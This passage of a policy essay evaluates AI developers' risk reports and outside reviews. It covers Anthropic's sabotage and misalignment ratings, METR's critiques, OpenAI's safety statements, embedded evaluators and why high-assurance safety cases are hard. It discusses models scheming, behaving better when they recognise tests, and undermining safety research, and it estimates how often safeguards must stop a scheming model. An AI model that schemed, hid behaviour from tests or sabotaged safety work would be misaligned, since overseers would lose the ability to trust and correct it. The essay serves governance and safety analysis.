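The report's claims give partial estimates for the limitations. Claim 1, for example, says that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. But each limitation concerns what to expect if a claim's rating is wrong, which the rating doesn't show. If there were a 20% chance that context-dependent misalignment would do a hundred times the harm Anthropic expects, that doubt would add about twenty times the original estimate to the expected harm, even though the original estimate would probably be right.

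The step from "very low" to "low" risk serves as a single allowance for all the uncertainty. This is better than ignoring the limitations, but nobody can check whether one step is enough. The limitations are also related, because a sudden jump in ability could both give a model covert capabilities and make it better at recognising tests, so several of the doubts could prove true at once.

Anthropic had no fixed limit to compare the total risk with, because its policy is to judge whether the benefits justify the risks. The report therefore discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, which depend more on the company than on any one model. They would count just as much in favour of a riskier model if Anthropic needed it to keep up with competitors, so it is hard to see what level of risk would be too high for them to justify. The report also considers how much risk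 Anthropic adds to what other developers already impose, which raises the same problem.

Since its previous report, Anthropic had reworded its capability thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on biological weapons narrower, because it covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would like developers to honour their thresholds even then, because commitments are meant to apply when they become inconvenient.

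Anthropic is clearest about who is accountable, since its policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

The same document contains an example of an earlier acceptance that went wrong. In February, Anthropic assessed the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons, taking into account its classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had not been running on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap was therefore about nine months old when Anthropic published its February rating. Anthropic later revised that rating for the worse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security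 blog ai.rud.is.

Reopening the decision was right, and the US military's rules would have required it. Checking that a filter was switched on would have revealed the error, and that doesn't involve the difficult science of AI. Recording the assumptions behind the February rating, with a date for testing each one, might have led someone to make that check.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing this and other mistakes it could have kept quiet, such as a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. But he complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several of his objections without changing its conclusions. Under Assurance 2.0, those objections would still be unresolved.

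### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. They called it a "risk report", a term that can leave open whether the system is safe enough, because they did not claim to have brought the risk below a level set in advance.

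METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk was very low but had concerns about parts of the argument and evidence, as did an internal team at Anthropic.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and broadly accepted the conclusion. But it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, which would weaken the alignment results, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. Both worries are close to limitations Anthropic listed in August. METR also saw the text Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged the redactions by four criteria.

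A reviewer can reasonably reject an argument but accept its conclusion on other grounds. For example, Anthropic argued in April that its tests would probably have revealed coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview, meaning that the model consistently pursued aims of its own. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, criticised that argument but still thought a model at that level was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever the tests showed.

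That sort of agreement is good news about the current model but little evidence about the next one. If reviewers are reassured mainly because a model is too weak to do catastrophic harm, they will lose that reassurance as models improve. The developer will want to reuse the argument they criticised. A decision-maker should therefore ask reviewers separately whether they think the risk is low and whether they would still think so if the developer's argument were the only evidence.

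METR (2026) was more critical of another section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that AI might automate research and development, and concluded in May that the section did not adequately support its rating of "very low". According to METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. The survey also measured what employees believed, not the risk itself. Better evidence may be hard to get because, as ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best tests of this ability had stopped distinguishing between models by August.

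On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but not check its evidence against company records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

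Even if a company never uses its power to block reviews, that power makes a run of mild reviews weaker evidence than it appears, because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed. The timing also matters, because the review came out more than two months after the report, when Anthropic had been using the models for some time.

### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI has published more about its general approach than about the remaining risk from particular models. In its September statement on training, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration. It said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and OpenAI is working on a framework to formalise them.

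In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. After release, the company adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

Neither statement includes a top claim that a particular model is safe enough, so neither records an acceptance of risk as Anthropic's report does. OpenAI lists safeguards but doesn't estimate the risk from each remaining doubt or the total. Its test for enough protection is still its policy's phrase "sufficiently minimize", though the policy does make company leaders responsible for the decision. A developer could follow every guideline and still not know how much risk was left.

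OpenAI's approach has advantages, though. It would require documentation before a training run continues, when a developer can still change the model easily, whereas Anthropic's report came after the models were in use. Calling a safety case an aspiration is also more honest than using the term for a document that falls short of one. But the aspiration has no deadline, so OpenAI cannot fail to meet it.

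OpenAI later proposed that all leading developers be required to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their systems exceeded an agreed level of ability. According to ai-today.org's summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the level or what would count as passing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers have gained better access since the first sabotage review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than it had in its earlier work. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from developers' own use of AI.

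Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

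People with this kind of access can check the assumptions behind an accepted risk as well as the reasoning. For example, a reviewer inside the company can ask whether a filter is strong enough, as a reader of the report can, but may also discover that it isn't running.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can criticise Anthropic, but it can't stop a release, and it has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. At OpenAI, a doubt outside every evaluator's agreed scope might get no independent attention, and a delayed report could arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. It would help if each acceptance recorded which doubts the evaluators had examined, which they had not, and whether they reported before or after someone signed it.

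### If high-assurance cases are out of reach

So far, reviewers have mostly agreed that current models pose little catastrophic risk. It will be harder to show that risk is low for systems that outperform the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Some AI safety researchers hope for "high-assurance" safety cases for these systems, which would show that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very small. There are good reasons to think companies will not produce them, at least if such systems arrive within a few years.

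If the limit were a 0.25% chance of catastrophe over the company's whole lifetime, the developer would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model, which no company can yet do. It would also have to deal with scheming. With very favourable evidence, an assessor might put the chance that the model was scheming at 3%. To reduce the risk to 0.25%, safeguards would have to prevent a catastrophe in at least eleven out of twelve cases where the model was working against them. A 0.25% risk from scheming would use up the entire limit, leaving no room for the risks from theft, from people inside the company using the model to seize power, or from the next model.

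The model might well still be safe. Reaching an 80% chance that everything is fine is much easier than being able to demonstrate that it is. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research needed, but the developer would have to trust them not to undermine it, and undermining safety research is the first item on Anthropic's list of pathways.

A company that could not make its safety case would have to wait, perhaps for years, while its competitors continued development. Anthropic warns in its policy that pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead, and some people who take the danger seriously would not want the most responsible company to be the only one to stop.

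The argument is persuasive about what a single company will do under competition. It is less convincing as a reason to keep competing, because the leaders of every company can believe that theirs is the careful one. It is also little help in predicting what companies would do if governments made them all meet the same standard. And companies do sometimes delay their work for safety. According to ai-today.org, OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, though that is still far from waiting years for a proof.

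Safety cases can still be useful despite this argument, because a developer that seriously attempts one and fails learns which claims it cannot support. A looser limit, such as 5%, would be easier to meet, but few people would call a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe acceptable. A company that intends to go ahead regardless may write something that looks like a safety case, but with a conclusion it chose in advance and wording stretched to fit.

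It would be better to publish an estimate of the risk and admit that it doesn't amount to a case for safety. For an imaginary model, the central passage might read:

> We think there is about a 2% chance that this model is severely misaligned in a way our tests missed, and we cannot rule out 10%. If it is, we think our safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but we have not shown this. We do not consider this risk acceptable by the standards of other industries. We are continuing because our competitors are, and because we think we can reduce the overall danger by staying among the leaders. We would stop if our upper estimate reached 20%, or if all our main competitors agreed to stop.

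Outsiders could challenge every sentence of the statement. An engineer could dispute the 2% estimate, and a regulator could reject the decision without disputing any of the estimates. A competitor could offer to stop too. The statement would embarrass the company, and its lawyers would probably advise against making it, particularly if rivals were still calling their own risks "low".

An honest report would also cover the risk from future models. Anthropic's misalignment rating covers the models it had in July, including the harm they might do by corrupting later ones, but not the risk from those later models. A developer usually decides to build its next model while it is still assessing the current one. If it already expects to lack a strong safety case for the next model, its board and the public need to know before training starts.
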